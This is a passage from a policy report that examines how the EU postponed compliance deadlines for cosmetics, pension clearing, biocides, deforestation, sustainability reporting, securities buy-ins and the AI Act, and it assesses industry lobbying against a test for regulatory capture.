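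The duty that took effect in 2023 was also narrower than the one in the 2012 law. Pension funds must clear only if their positions exceed certain thresholds, such as €3 billion in interest rate derivatives, according to DerivSource. The 2019 reform had introduced thresholds for financial firms in general. The thresholds exempt only the funds whose default would do the least damage. The core of the duty survived, unlike the rule on mandatory buy-ins for failed securities trades, which the EU postponed and then cut back.

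Until June 2023 the exempt funds could keep trading directly with banks, which often accept bonds as collateral. No default by an exempt fund spread through the financial system in that time. This is weak evidence that the delay was safe, because clearing is meant to help in rare crises, and none of the relevant kind occurred in those seven years.

### The unfinished review of biocides

Biocides are products that kill or repel harmful organisms, from bacteria to rats. When the EU began to regulate them in 1998, thousands were already on sale. Legislators let them stay on the market while authorities reviewed each active substance, the ingredient that kills or repels the organism. For each substance and type of use, a national authority writes an assessment, experts from other countries check it through the chemicals agency ECHA, and the Commission decides.

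The European Commission's draft *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 528/2012* (2023) traces the review's deadlines. The review was due to end by 14 May 2010, but most applications arrived only between 2004 and 2008. In 2009 legislators extended the deadline to May 2014 because the work was running late. In 2013 the Commission extended it to the end of 2024, sorted the substances into six priority lists and then set a time limit for assessing each list. ECHA would have to issue 50 opinions a year to finish.

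ECHA almost reached that rate in 2016 and then slowed down. Most national authorities missed their time limits. The Commission gives lack of staff and money as one of the main reasons, along with late data from applicants, difficult scientific questions and changes in technical guidance. In 2017 the Commission also adopted new criteria for chemicals that disrupt hormones, so many applicants had to produce more data and authorities had to assess it.

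Less than half of the work was done when the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1398* (2024) moved the end date to 31 December 2030. In the draft, the Commission had called any later date unreasonable, because firms had applied so long ago and their products were still on sale.

The evaluations are progressing slowly. Around the time of an action plan agreed in 2020, 250 out of 700 were complete, or 36%, according to a parliamentary question in Chemycal's *Evaluation of biocidal active substances*. The Commission put the share at 46% in October 2023, and its *Simplification Omnibus Package* (2025) put it at 51% in September 2025. A later summary, *The European Commission’s proposal for a Food and Feed Safety Simplification Package*, gives 53%.

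Between October 2023 and September 2025 the share rose by five percentage points, or about 2.6 points a year. At that pace the review would end around 2044. To finish by the end of 2030, the authorities would have to work more than three times as fast. Le Blansch (2026) also considers the 2030 date unlikely to hold. That report, *BPR improvement options*, was written for the Dutch government and is based on conversations with twenty people and organisations.

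The delay has also created more work. Approvals usually last five to ten years, so authorities must now renew approvals for some substances, a few for the second time, before they have reviewed others for the first time. Every year of delay also gives scientists time to discover new concerns, which may require new tests. These renewals and tests are sensible for each substance, but they make the whole review harder to finish.

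The European Parliament and the Council of the EU also postponed a related deadline because the review was late. Firms that paid for safety data had the right to stop competitors using it without payment, and this right was to expire on 31 December 2025. *Extension of certain data protection periods* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) extends it to the end of 2030 for substances still under review in 2018. The Council gave its final approval only on 11 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council simplifies rules on biocides* (2026), more than four months after the old right had lapsed.

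Officials have tried several remedies, but none has made the process fast enough. The Commission wrote to ministers in 2015 and 2021 to ask for more staff, ECHA held workshops, and nine countries received a total of around €6.8 million from 2023.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed to make most approvals indefinite, with exceptions for the more hazardous substances. Authorities could still reopen an approval if new evidence appeared. The Commission expects the change to save industry about €71.5 million a year and free assessors to work on the unfinished review. PAN Europe (2026), a network that campaigns against hazardous pesticides, objects that ending regular renewals would weaken protection when many substances have not yet had a first full assessment. It would prefer more staff and the rejection of incomplete applications.

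The Commission's proposal might well speed up the first review, but only if governments keep the freed assessors working on biocides, and they have underfunded this work for years. The proposal would also make later checks less frequent. Member states endorsed a compromise on the wider package on 30 September 2026, but Parliament must also agree. PAN Europe's *EU Member States back weakening of pesticide safety* (2026) criticised the compromise for its effects on pesticides. The Commission had planned to finish a full evaluation of the biocides law in 2026, but it is now due around mid-2027, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of the Biocidal Products Regulation*.

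### Is a delay harmless if the duty survives?

A defender of these postponements could say that the EU kept its promises in the end. The cosmetics ban applies, pension funds clear their trades, and the biocides review continues. On this view, a delay loses some time but does lasting damage only if legislators abandon the rule.

As far as anyone can tell, the pension exemption left a risk in place for some years, but the risk did not materialise, and pensioners avoided the cost of holding extra cash. If a crisis had struck in 2020 and an exempt fund had failed, the postponements would look reckless.

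For cosmetics, the postponements delayed the sales ban by eleven years for most animal tests and fifteen for those hardest to replace. The ban could not undo the tests carried out in that time. When the bans took effect in 2009 and 2013, there was still no full set of alternatives, and firms coped by using existing ingredients and data. They might have coped with a ban in 1998 too, although there were so few alternatives then that they would have lost more new products.

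The claim is weakest for biocides. The Commission accepts that the safety of many substances on the market has not been established. National rules apply in the meantime, but only in countries that have them. The delay will have done little damage if a substance eventually passes, but if it fails in 2030, people and wildlife will have been exposed to it for three decades after the review began. Nobody will know how many substances fail until the review is finished. New substances generally need approval before they can be sold, so the delay also protects old products from competitors that may be safer.

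The duty has survived only in a limited sense, because after a quarter of a century it has reached about half of the substances it covers. A review can stay in law indefinitely without being completed if its end date keeps moving back.

### Why two of the series ended

The EU ended both successful series of postponements without a complete technical solution, having decided that the remaining gaps were tolerable. In 2013 cosmetics firms still lacked alternatives to several animal tests, and in 2022 the Commission still saw a problem with pension funds' access to cash.

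Both delays also ended after the Commission lost the power to extend them on its own. It had postponed the cosmetics ban by itself in 1997 and 2000, but after 2003 it needed Parliament and the Council. Its power to extend the pension exemption expired in 2023. By contrast, the biocides law lets the Commission extend the review for a set period whenever progress requires it, with no limit on the number of extensions. The Commission has already extended it twice.

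Deadlines can still slip when changing them requires a new law. Parliament and the Council changed the medical device deadlines four times in four years. Whether a deadline held seems to have depended on what would have happened if it had been enforced. A cosmetics firm without an alternative test could keep selling its existing range, and a pension fund could borrow cash at some cost. But thousands of medical devices would have lost their certificates, and hospitals might have run short. The biocides review has the same problem. If the EU enforced the 2030 date with a third of the substances unreviewed, it would have to take disinfectants and preservatives off the market without knowing whether they were unsafe, or leave them on sale unchecked.

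It also matters who loses when a deadline is missed. After 2003, cosmetics firms knew they would lose the chance to use new ingredients if the alternatives weren't ready, so they had a reason to help develop those alternatives. A national authority that misses a biocides deadline loses nothing, and the firm whose product is awaiting a decision can keep selling it. A firm that doubts its substance will be approved may even benefit from submitting data late.

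The Commission published regular progress reports in all three cases, so the reports do not explain the different outcomes. The biocides reports have described the same staff shortage for years. Rejecting incomplete applications, as PAN Europe suggests, would at least give applicants something to lose. It would also let authorities remove products a few at a time, which is easier to enforce than a single date for hundreds of substances. Authorities would still need enough staff to assess the complete applications, and the Commission has not secured that by writing to ministers.

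## Case histories in which postponement was followed by narrower rules

The EU postponed its rules on deforestation, on sustainability reporting and due diligence, and on failed securities trades, then cut each of them back before most firms had to comply. Cosmetics firms and pension funds, by contrast, eventually had to do most of what the EU had first required of them.

The order of events doesn't show whether the delay caused the cut. A delay gives opponents time to organise, and a lighter rule looks attractive if firms are still unprepared on the new date. But legislators who have turned against a rule may postpone it first because they can agree on a date faster than on new content, in which case they would probably have cut the rule anyway. The best evidence is what they had already proposed when they agreed to the delay.

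### Two delays for the deforestation law

The deforestation regulation covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, soy, wood and rubber. A company that sells these goods, or many of the products made from them, in the EU must be able to show that they do not come from land deforested after 2020. The original version required companies to trace the goods to a plot of land, assess the risk and file a "due diligence statement" in an EU database. The law entered into force in June 2023, and large companies were to comply from 30 December 2024.

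On 2 October 2024 the Commission proposed delaying the EU Deforestation Regulation by a year. In its announcement, reprinted in EU Reporter's *Commission strengthens support for EU Deforestation Regulation implementation* (2024), it cited both trading partners' worries about their preparations and uneven progress among European firms. Olaf Scholz, then the German chancellor, had also called for a delay, according to *EU Commission proposes a 12 month extension to implementation* (2024), a bulletin from the law firm Baker McKenzie.

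The Commission described its tools as "technically ready" and said the delay did not put the substance of the law in question. The database opened that December. But the Commission published much of its guidance only on the day it proposed the delay, and it had not yet decided which countries posed a low risk of deforestation, which firms need to know to work out how much checking they must do. It published the list of countries in May 2025, almost five months after the law was originally due to apply, so firms had a fair case for more time.

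In November 2024 Parliament voted by 371 to 240 to narrow the law by adding a "no risk" category for countries with stable or growing forests, whose products would have needed far less checking. The Council rejected the category, Parliament dropped it in December, and the first postponement changed only the dates.

Even the database was less ready than it looked. In 2025 the Commission recalculated the traffic the database would have to handle and found far more than it had expected, according to the European Commission's *Simplification review on the Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2026). Every large company in a supply chain had to file a statement, so one shipment of coffee could need statements from the importer, the roaster and the supermarket. Companies could also connect their own computers to the database and file in bulk.

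In October 2025 the Commission proposed to reduce the number of statements. The proposal would have kept the December 2025 date for large and medium-sized companies, with six months' leniency, and moved the date for micro and small firms from 30 June to 30 December 2026. Parliament and the Council instead gave all companies another year, until 30 December 2026 for larger ones and 30 June 2027 for most micro and small firms. They also required the Commission to look for further simplifications by 30 April 2026.

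Both postponements appeared in the Official Journal on 23 December, a week before the deadline each one moved. A firm that intended to comply on time therefore had to finish its preparations before it knew whether it needed them.

### What the law lost along the way

The table lists the main changes of content, with the effects that the European Commission estimates.

| When | Change | Estimated effect |
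|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | One statement a year can cover many shipments | About 11% lower cost per company |
| May 2025 | The Commission rates more countries as low risk than it had planned | 51% of importers face half the normal cost, up from an assumed 20% |
| December 2025 | Only the first company to put a product on the EU market files a statement | 95% lower cost for companies further down the chain |
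| December 2025 | Small farmers and foresters in low-risk countries file one declaration instead of repeated statements | 95% lower cost for them |
| December 2025 and July 2026 | Books, leather and retreaded tyres leave the law, while soluble coffee and some palm oil products join it | Importers covered fall from 352,000 to 275,000 |

The Commission adopted the latest product list on 13 July 2026 (EUbusiness, *Brussels adopts implementation measures for EU's Deforestation Regulation*, 2026). The list exempts cattle hides and leather (dpa-AFX, *EU-Kommission nimmt Leder aus Regeln zum Waldschutz aus*, 2026). Cattle account for more than half of the deforestation linked to the seven commodities, but the law still covers beef.

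The European Commission expects total yearly compliance costs to fall by about 75%, from €8.1 billion to €2.0 billion. It calculates these figures by multiplying the number of companies by an assumed cost for each, such as €10,000 for an importer that buys from a country without a low-risk rating. Their accuracy therefore depends on those assumptions. The estimate also leaves out the one-off cost of setting up systems and training staff, which well-prepared companies have already paid.

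Lower costs do not necessarily weaken protection. The company that first brings the coffee into the EU must still trace it to the plot where it was grown, and a supermarket's repeat filing adds little information about a forest in Peru. But the old rules also required large companies further down the chain to confirm that somebody had done the checks. Now the first buyer after the importer only has to keep any reference numbers it receives. If it receives none, it may assume in good faith that its supplier did not have to provide one. As a result, fewer companies are in a position to notice if an importer files a false statement or files nothing.

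The Commission's estimate of the law's benefits doesn't measure how much this matters. The Commission expects the law to prevent 208,000 hectares of deforestation a year, worth about €7 billion together with the carbon emissions avoided. This figure assumes that the law prevents all the deforestation linked to the goods it covers. The estimate would therefore fall if a product were removed from the law, but not if nobody checked the statements.

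On the same assumption, the two years of delay caused the loss of 416,000 hectares of forest. The real figure must be lower, since some of that land would have been cleared to supply other markets. The cut-off date stayed at the end of 2020, so a farmer who cleared forest in 2025 still can't lawfully supply the EU from that plot once the law applies. This gave producers a reason to comply during the delay that AI developers don't have, because the cut-off for the AI Act's legacy exemption moved with the compliance deadline.

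### Who gained by waiting

Because of the cuts, some companies gained much more from waiting than others. In the earlier worked example, preparing early costs 100, a last-minute rush costs 140, and preparing at leisure after a postponement costs 95. A retailer that waits, and whose duty shrinks by 95%, pays less than 5 if the deadline is postponed. If it had foreseen the cut, it would have prepared early only if it put the chance of a postponement below about 0.3. An importer that saves only 11% would have prepared early if it put that chance below about 0.7.

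In autumn 2025 food companies that had prepared for the law, including Nestlé, Ferrero and Olam Agri, urged the Commission not to postpone it again. They had a commercial interest in this, because a delay lets competitors keep selling cheaper, untraced goods. But the request is also evidence that some large buyers of cocoa and palm oil thought they could comply in 2025. Mongabay's *Who’s implementing EUDR?* (2026), a collection of reporting from producer countries, describes soy traders preparing quietly in November 2025 and includes a December 2024 report on the uncertainty the first delay had created for cocoa companies and farmers.

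Much of the other evidence on readiness measures activity rather than results. The European Commission says its online training has reached more than 33,000 people and that at least 25 producer countries are running over 60 government programmes linked to the law. Ethiopia has a digital system that tracks coffee from the farm to the port, and Ghana has mapped thousands of cocoa farms. National authorities have run trial inspections with volunteer companies. The review doesn't give the share of companies that could file a correct statement today, the kind of figure payment supervisors had in 2020.

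IEEP's *Ready for the EUDR* (2026) advertised a September 2026 event, held by the think tanks IEEP and WRI, whose central message was that business is ready for the regulation. Mongabay's reporters are less confident and find persistent problems with data accuracy, complicated supply chains and the treatment of small farmers. Both accounts can be right, because a company with a few large suppliers can comply much more easily than one that buys from thousands of smallholders.

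Preparation may also spread beyond the EU's own imports. The non-profit Trase found that for coffee producers that ship most, but not all, of their coffee to the EU, meeting the rules for all of it would often cost less than running two separate supply chains (Angel, 2026, *EU deforestation law to force compliance even on non-EU coffee supply chains*). This prediction about costs still needs to be tested against what the producers do after December.

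### Will the December 2026 date hold?

Postponed compliance deadlines probably weaken safety regulation. The Commission published its review of the EU deforestation law on 4 May 2026, four days late, and proposed no further change to the legal text. It had already told companies and campaigners in February that it would not, at a private meeting described in Euractiv's *EU to tweak product list under deforestation rules without reopening text* (2026). In late October the rules were still due on 30 December, according to Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026). On 3 December the Austrian newspaper Heute, in *Bereits Ende Dezember neuer Preis-Hammer im Supermarkt* (2026), still told readers to expect them at the end of the month.

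In 2024 and 2025 the Commission proposed changes by October, and Parliament and the Council took until the week before Christmas to adopt them. To make another change before the current deadline, they would have to start and finish in under four weeks. If the deadline holds, most companies will have to comply exactly two years later than the 2023 law originally required, and with lighter duties.

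The database problem links the delays to the lighter duties. The Commission dealt with the overload by reducing the number of statements, which also cut most companies' duties. The first delay arguably did some good by revealing the overload, which might have caused chaos if the law had applied in December 2024. But the overload can't explain why legislators exempted books or ordered another review.

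Pressure to narrow the law also predated its postponement, as Parliament's vote for a "no risk" category shows. Companies and governments asked for a similar category again in 2026. SEJ's *US Corporate Lobbyists in ‘Blitz’ To Dilute EU Deforestation Law* (2026) cites an investigation by the campaign group Mighty Earth, which accuses American lobbyists of spending two years trying both to postpone the law and to weaken it.

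The first delay probably still mattered, because it gave those who wanted narrower rules a second chance. In December 2024 the Council was willing to change the date the law would apply but not its content, and a year later it agreed to change both. If the law had applied in between, companies would have spent money on compliance, and the well-prepared ones would have had more to lose from a change. This history is consistent with the same political pressure causing both the delay and the narrowing, and with the delay making the narrowing easier.

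### Sustainability reporting: the delay as part of the cut

The EU's 2022 directive on corporate sustainability reporting required companies to publish detailed information on their environmental and social effects. Listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees had to start with the 2024 financial year. Other large companies were to follow for 2025 and smaller listed companies for 2026. A second directive, adopted in 2024 and covering due diligence, goes further by requiring very large companies to look for and address human rights abuses and environmental damage in their own operations and among their suppliers.

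On 26 February 2025 the Commission proposed both to postpone companies' reporting and due diligence duties and to cut them. Parliament and the Council passed the postponement in seven weeks, as Directive (EU) 2025/794, known as "stop-the-clock", but took a year to pass the law that cut the duties. The directive gave companies that had not started reporting two more years and delayed the first due diligence duties by one year.

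| | Original law | Commission's proposal, February 2025 | Final law, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Large companies (broadly, from 250 employees) and smaller listed ones | Companies with over 1,000 employees and a modest turnover or balance sheet | Companies with over 1,000 employees and over €450 million turnover |
| Companies reporting, roughly | 50,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 to 7,500 |
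| Who must carry out due diligence | EU companies with over 1,000 employees and over €450 million turnover | No change | EU companies with over 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion turnover |
| Companies carrying out due diligence, roughly | 7,000 | 7,000 | 1,500 |
| Start of due diligence | July 2027 | July 2028 | July 2029 |

The numbers of companies are estimates, and the due diligence figures include large companies from outside the EU. The final law also dropped the duty to adopt a climate transition plan and the EU-wide rules on companies' liability for harm.

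The Commission wanted this delay because it planned to narrow the rules, so the delay clearly didn't cause the original plan. Companies weren't waiting for the reporting standards, which had been law since 2023. Without the delay, thousands of companies would have had to report for a year or two and then drop out of scope. For them, stop-the-clock was in effect an early exemption, and it strongly suggested that further preparation would waste money.

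The political change had begun earlier, when elections in June 2024 moved Parliament to the right. That September, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, singled out both directives as a burden on companies in his report on European competitiveness. In November, EU leaders called for a sharp reduction in reporting requirements. Campaign groups later complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had prepared its package too hastily, but these events had made its direction predictable.

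The cuts grew after stop-the-clock, however. The Commission's February 2025 proposal left the due diligence directive's size thresholds unchanged, but a year later legislators removed more than three quarters of the companies from its scope. It's hard to say how much the delay contributed, but it did take away the pressure to agree quickly, and in November 2025 the centre-right in Parliament won the vote on its position with support from parties further to the right. An approaching deadline might have forced an earlier compromise with smaller cuts, or a second emergency delay.

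Stop-the-clock did not cover the companies that reported first, and they published reports for 2024 on schedule. The final law still exempted those with 1,000 employees or fewer, or with turnover of €450 million or less. The AI Act's duty on staff knowledge of AI was also weakened after it had started to apply. Duties already in force can therefore be cut once political support for them has gone, which weakens the claim that delay made the cuts possible.

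Share prices can't easily separate the two effects either. Investors learned of the proposed delay and the proposed cut on the same day, so a jump in the shares of affected companies could reflect relief at having more time or hope of never having to report. A better measure of preparation is how many of the companies released from the requirement publish a report anyway. A company that had built its reporting system by early 2025 had already paid much of the cost, and its banks and large customers may still ask for the data. This measure would still miss companies that had prepared but chose not to publish.

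### Buy-ins: from duty to last resort

Sellers of shares or bonds should deliver them to the buyer within a few days. If a seller doesn't have the securities in time, an agent can buy them from somebody else, and the original seller pays any extra cost. This is called a buy-in. Buyers could often choose this remedy, but Regulation (EU) No 909/2014, on central securities depositories, made it compulsory after a set number of days and imposed daily cash penalties for late delivery.

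The detailed rules were to apply from 13 September 2020. The Commission postponed them twice without changing what they required. It first moved the date to February 2021, to allow time to build the settlement systems' software for calculating penalties, and then to February 2022, because the pandemic had slowed the work.

Traders had objected to compulsory buy-ins for years. ICMA, the bond market's trade association, argued that dealers would stop offering to sell bonds they did not already hold, or would charge more to do so. That would hurt ordinary investors, since many corporate bonds trade only rarely. The reasoning is sound, although it came from the firms that would have borne the cost. In March 2020 failed trades rose sharply as markets fell, and compulsory buy-ins at that moment would have forced agents to buy scarce securities at panic prices.

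By July 2021 the Commission had reviewed the regulation and concluded that the buy-in rules needed to change. Parliament and the Council then agreed that these rules would apply later than the rest of the package. That change could not take effect before February 2022, so ESMA asked national supervisors not to prioritise enforcing the buy-in rules. The Commission later set a new date of November 2025.

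The requirement was narrowed before the new date arrived. In March 2022 the Commission proposed to make buy-ins a fallback, and Regulation (EU) 2023/2845 did so at the end of 2023. Buy-ins are now compulsory only if the Commission imposes them for particular securities or transactions. It may do so only if penalties have not reduced late deliveries and those late deliveries threaten financial stability.

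The cash penalties show that repeated postponement need not lead to narrower rules. They were part of the same package as the buy-ins and were twice postponed alongside them, yet they have applied since 1 February 2022. Traders disliked the penalties too, but fewer people thought they would damage the market. How widely each rule was considered a bad one explains the difference better than the delays do.

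The delays still changed what happened. If the 2020 date had held, buy-ins would have started during the pandemic, giving legislators evidence of their effects instead of forecasts. Legislators might then have repealed the rule sooner, or found that the fears about it were exaggerated. Anyone who thinks the original rule was badly designed can count this as a successful postponement, because it gave legislators time to correct a mistake before it did harm.

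### The cases side by side

The table covers every EU duty discussed so far whose deadline slipped, including the AI Act's. "Narrowed" refers to changes that have become law.

| Duty | Postponements | Conditions for firms | What was missing | Does the duty apply? | Narrowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New certificates for medical devices and diagnostics | 4 | Yes, in 2023 and 2024 | Notified bodies, complete files from manufacturers | To new products, but not yet to most older ones | Not yet, but the Commission has proposed it |
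| Identity checks for online card payments | 1, by supervisors | Yes, migration plans and progress reports | Systems at shops and card schemes | Yes | No |
| Ban on selling cosmetics tested on animals | 3 | No | Alternative tests | Yes | No |
| Central clearing for pension funds | 5 | No | A reliable source of cash | Yes, to large users | Slightly |
| Review of biocides | 3 | No | Staff at national authorities | About half done | Not yet, but the Commission has proposed fewer renewals |
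| Deforestation checks | 2 | No | Database capacity, guidance, country ratings | Due on 30 December 2026 | Yes |
| Sustainability reporting | 1 | No | Nothing essential | To the largest companies | Yes, heavily |
| Corporate due diligence | 2 | No | Nothing essential | Due in July 2029 | Yes, heavily |
| Mandatory buy-ins | 3 | No | Penalty software, then agreement on the rule itself | No | Yes, to a last resort |
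| High-risk AI systems | 1 | No | Standards, guidance, national authorities | Due in December 2027 and August 2028 | Slightly |

Legislators have narrowed six of the ten duties, and the Commission wants to lighten two more. This does not mean that the EU weakens 60% of the rules it postpones.

These cases were included because their delays attracted attention, and delays attract more attention when the rule is disputed. A technical standard that slipped by six months and then applied without complaint is easy to miss, so the table probably overstates how often duties shrink. The proportion also depends on how cases are grouped. It would be five out of nine if reporting and due diligence were counted as one case, since one package changed both.

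The cases aren't independent either. The cuts to deforestation checks, reporting, due diligence and high-risk AI all became law between December 2025 and July 2026, and the Commission proposed its changes for medical devices and biocides in December 2025. The same Parliament therefore dealt with six of the eight duties that legislators have cut, or may cut, during the same campaign to simplify EU law. Those six are closer to one observation than to six when estimating how often delay leads to weaker rules.

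Even ten independent cases drawn at random would be too few to estimate the true rate precisely. A result of six out of ten would have a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 88%. The most encouraging pattern in the table is that legislators have so far narrowed neither of the two duties whose delays came with conditions. But two cases can't establish that conditions protect a rule, especially while a proposal to lighten the medical device rules is before Parliament.

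These cases also lack a proper comparison group. The GDPR and REACH kept their dates, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed to relax parts of the GDPR as well. To estimate the effect of delay, someone would have to list all the EU laws from a given period that gave firms time to prepare, record which ones legislators postponed, and compare how often they later cut the duties in each group.

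The cases in the table are still enough to rule out some sweeping claims. A postponed duty can survive intact, as the cosmetics ban did after three delays, or disappear almost completely, as compulsory buy-ins did. The number of postponements is also a poor guide to the outcome, since pension funds got five and now clear their trades, while most companies due to report on sustainability got one and will never have to report.

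The stated reason for a delay is a better guide to what follows than the delay itself. Legislators postponed sustainability reporting, due diligence and, on the third occasion, buy-ins because the Commission already planned to change the rules, and large cuts followed each time. When they postponed a duty because something needed to apply it was missing, the results ranged from full application to substantial cuts. The July 2026 delay for high-risk AI belongs in this second group, judging by the reasons Parliament and the Council gave. A future proposal to postpone the AI rules again while reviewing their content would be a much stronger sign of cuts.

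## Lobbying records and the test for regulatory capture

Dozens of companies asked the EU to postpone the AI Act, and the EU then postponed part of it. Critics call this regulatory capture, meaning that the industry steered the rules away from the public interest and towards its own. This is a claim about causes, so the order of events can't prove it.

### From Stigler to a stricter test

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and design it for their own benefit, often to keep competitors out. One of his examples was occupational licensing, which limits who may enter a trade. To detect capture, he looked at who gained from a rule and inferred that legislators had intended that result.

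The problem with Stigler's method is that almost every rule benefits somebody, so a search for winners nearly always finds some (Carpenter and Moss, 2014, *Preventing Regulatory Capture*). By this method, the 2020 delay for medical devices would look like capture because it saved manufacturers money during a pandemic.

Carpenter and Moss instead ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

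1. An account of the public interest that is "defeasible", meaning definite enough for somebody to show that it is wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

A motive isn't enough to prove capture. If a son argues with his father days before the father's murder, the police should question the son, but no court should convict him because of the argument. Carpenter and Moss also don't accept boasts or predictions as proof. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president that the new federal railway commission would come to share the railways' views. Scholars have cited the letter as proof of capture ever since, but it shows only what Olney expected.

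Stigler described industries that wanted regulation, but most of the AI companies in this dispute wanted less of it. Carpenter and Moss call the weakening of rules under industry influence "corrosive capture". They think open deregulation by elected legislators is less likely to qualify than an agency's quiet failure to enforce the law. Parliament and the Council postponed AI Act deadlines openly, which makes capture harder to prove, though industries can capture legislatures too.

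Even the first requirement is difficult to meet for the AI Act. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that laws already passed can serve as a measure of the public interest. By that measure, the 2024 Act set the standard and the postponement departed from it. But the 2026 amendment is also a law, passed by the same institutions. Anyone who prefers the 2024 version as the standard has to explain why the later decision should count for less, for example because legislators made it hastily and without the usual evidence.

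### Who asked for the delay and who opposed it

Until mid-2025, the companies lobbying against the Act were mainly large American technology firms, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. US Vice President JD Vance also attacked "excessive" EU regulation in February 2025, according to AFP's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025), and the Chinese state newspaper China Daily reported that the US government had lobbied for a delay.

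Some European governments also wanted a pause. At a meeting of ministers on 5 June, Poland suggested a possible pause and the Czech Republic called for one of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. That month the Commission said it was open to a pause if the tools firms needed to comply weren't ready, as MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025) noted.

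The best-known request came on 3 July, when 46 executives from companies including Airbus, ASML and Mistral published an open letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop" for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. According to Euronews' *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (2025), they wanted the delay to allow reasonable implementation and "further simplification of the new rules". They therefore wanted it partly to get the rules themselves changed.

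The Commission at first refused to postpone the deadlines. By November it had French and German backing for easing the rules, according to Armangau and Genovese (2025), and on 19 November it proposed the postponement.

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, summarises the replies the Commission received when it asked for evidence that autumn. Several business representatives wanted later dates for high-risk systems, while campaign groups and citizens saw no need for a delay. Small and medium-sized firms asked for guidance, support tools and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law.

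BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objected to the delay and most of the accompanying cuts. The EU's data protection authorities supported the general aim of easing the Act's introduction but opposed some of the cuts, including the end of public registration for certain systems. In Parliament, the Social Democrats called the wider digital package unacceptable deregulation.

Yet in March 2026 the two responsible committees backed the AI part by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. They had restored a simplified registration duty but kept the delay, which suggests that much of the opposition in Parliament concerned particular cuts more than the new dates. Digital rights groups still opposed the law after the May deal, when EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with Amnesty International, Access Now and others, urged members of Parliament to reject all of it.

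### What the lobbying counts can show

Most published lobbying figures come from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence on politics and opposed the postponement. They compile the figures from the EU's Transparency Register, where organisations declare their lobbying. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* gives their main findings. Technology companies' annual spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, and the number of full-time lobbyists rose from 699 to 890. Between January and June 2025, these companies reported meeting the Commission 146 times and members of Parliament 232 times.

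AI was often on the agenda, but the totals don't show how many meetings covered the high-risk deadline or what the companies said about it. The register also has gaps. Daniel Freund (2026), a Green member of Parliament, notes that registration isn't legally mandatory and there are no effective sanctions, so the accuracy of the data depends on the companies' own entries.

Corporate Europe Observatory has also counted who met the commissioners involved in the simplification programme, which covers far more than AI. The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* (2026), a summary by another campaign group, reports that 84% of the meetings of 13 commissioners in 2025 were with business and 7.8% with civil society. The Commission also held "reality checks", confidential discussions with people who apply the rules in practice. On average, 79% of participants came from business,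 and 7 of the 22 sessions included only business participants.

The Good Lobby concedes that such an imbalance is "not unusual in EU policymaking". If business had similar access when the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, access alone can't explain why policy changed in 2025. The reality checks are more troubling as evidence. A company can explain what a bias test costs, but is unlikely to know what happened to the applicants its software wrongly rejected. Officials who hear mainly from companies may overestimate the burden of a rule relative to its benefits, even if everyone is honest.

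### What firms requested and what they got

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares quotations from industry papers with the Commission's proposal. The similarities are real, but the two groups were looking for matches and published before the final negotiations. The table adds the final law and several requests that failed. DigitalEurope, Dot Europe and CCIA are trade associations whose members include large American technology companies.

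| Request | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Two more years for high-risk rules (open letter), or at least 12 months after standards appear (DigitalEurope) | Up to 16 months for sensitive uses and 12 for regulated products, less if standards and other tools were ready sooner | 16 and 12 months, fixed |
| Two more years for duties on general-purpose models (open letter) | No delay | No delay |
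| No public registration of systems that providers consider not high-risk (Dot Europe) | Granted | Refused, but providers publish less information |
| Use of sensitive personal data to correct bias in all AI systems (Google) | Granted, with safeguards | Granted, with safeguards |
| Rules for AI in regulated products moved into product laws (several business associations) | Not proposed | Granted for machinery only |
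| A year's grace for marking AI-generated content from existing systems (CCIA) | Six months | Four months |
| No binding duty on firms to ensure staff understand AI (telecoms associations) | Granted | Weaker duty kept |

According to EDRi, firms also failed to remove the fundamental rights impact assessments that some users of high-risk systems must carry out. Overall, the Commission's proposal was closer to the industry's requests than the final law was, with machinery the main exception.

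A match between a request and a law is weak evidence of influence. CCIA asked for fixed deadlines of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and those dates became law, but the Commission had already proposed them as the latest possible dates. Campaign groups asked legislators to restore registration, and legislators largely did, but this does not show that the groups had captured Parliament.

Internal documents would be better evidence. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl cite a court document in which Google claimed success in "slowing down and delaying" an earlier EU privacy law. This is good evidence of Google's aims but weaker evidence of what it achieved, for the same reason as Olney's letter. No similar document about the AI Act seems to have become public.

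The machinery exemption is the best candidate for capture. The Commission hadn't proposed it, business associations asked for something broader in March 2026, and EDRi describes intense pressure from industry and the German government in the final negotiations. Late standards would justify giving machinery more time, but not moving it permanently to a different law. Even in this case, it isn't yet clear whether the second requirement is met, because the Commission hasn't written the AI requirements that will apply to machines instead.

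### How the Commission prepared its proposals

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has examined how the Commission prepared three other sets of proposals, on migrant smuggling, farm policy and sustainability rules for companies. Each time, the Commission had called the matter urgent and skipped both a public consultation and an impact assessment, which compares the likely effects of different options.

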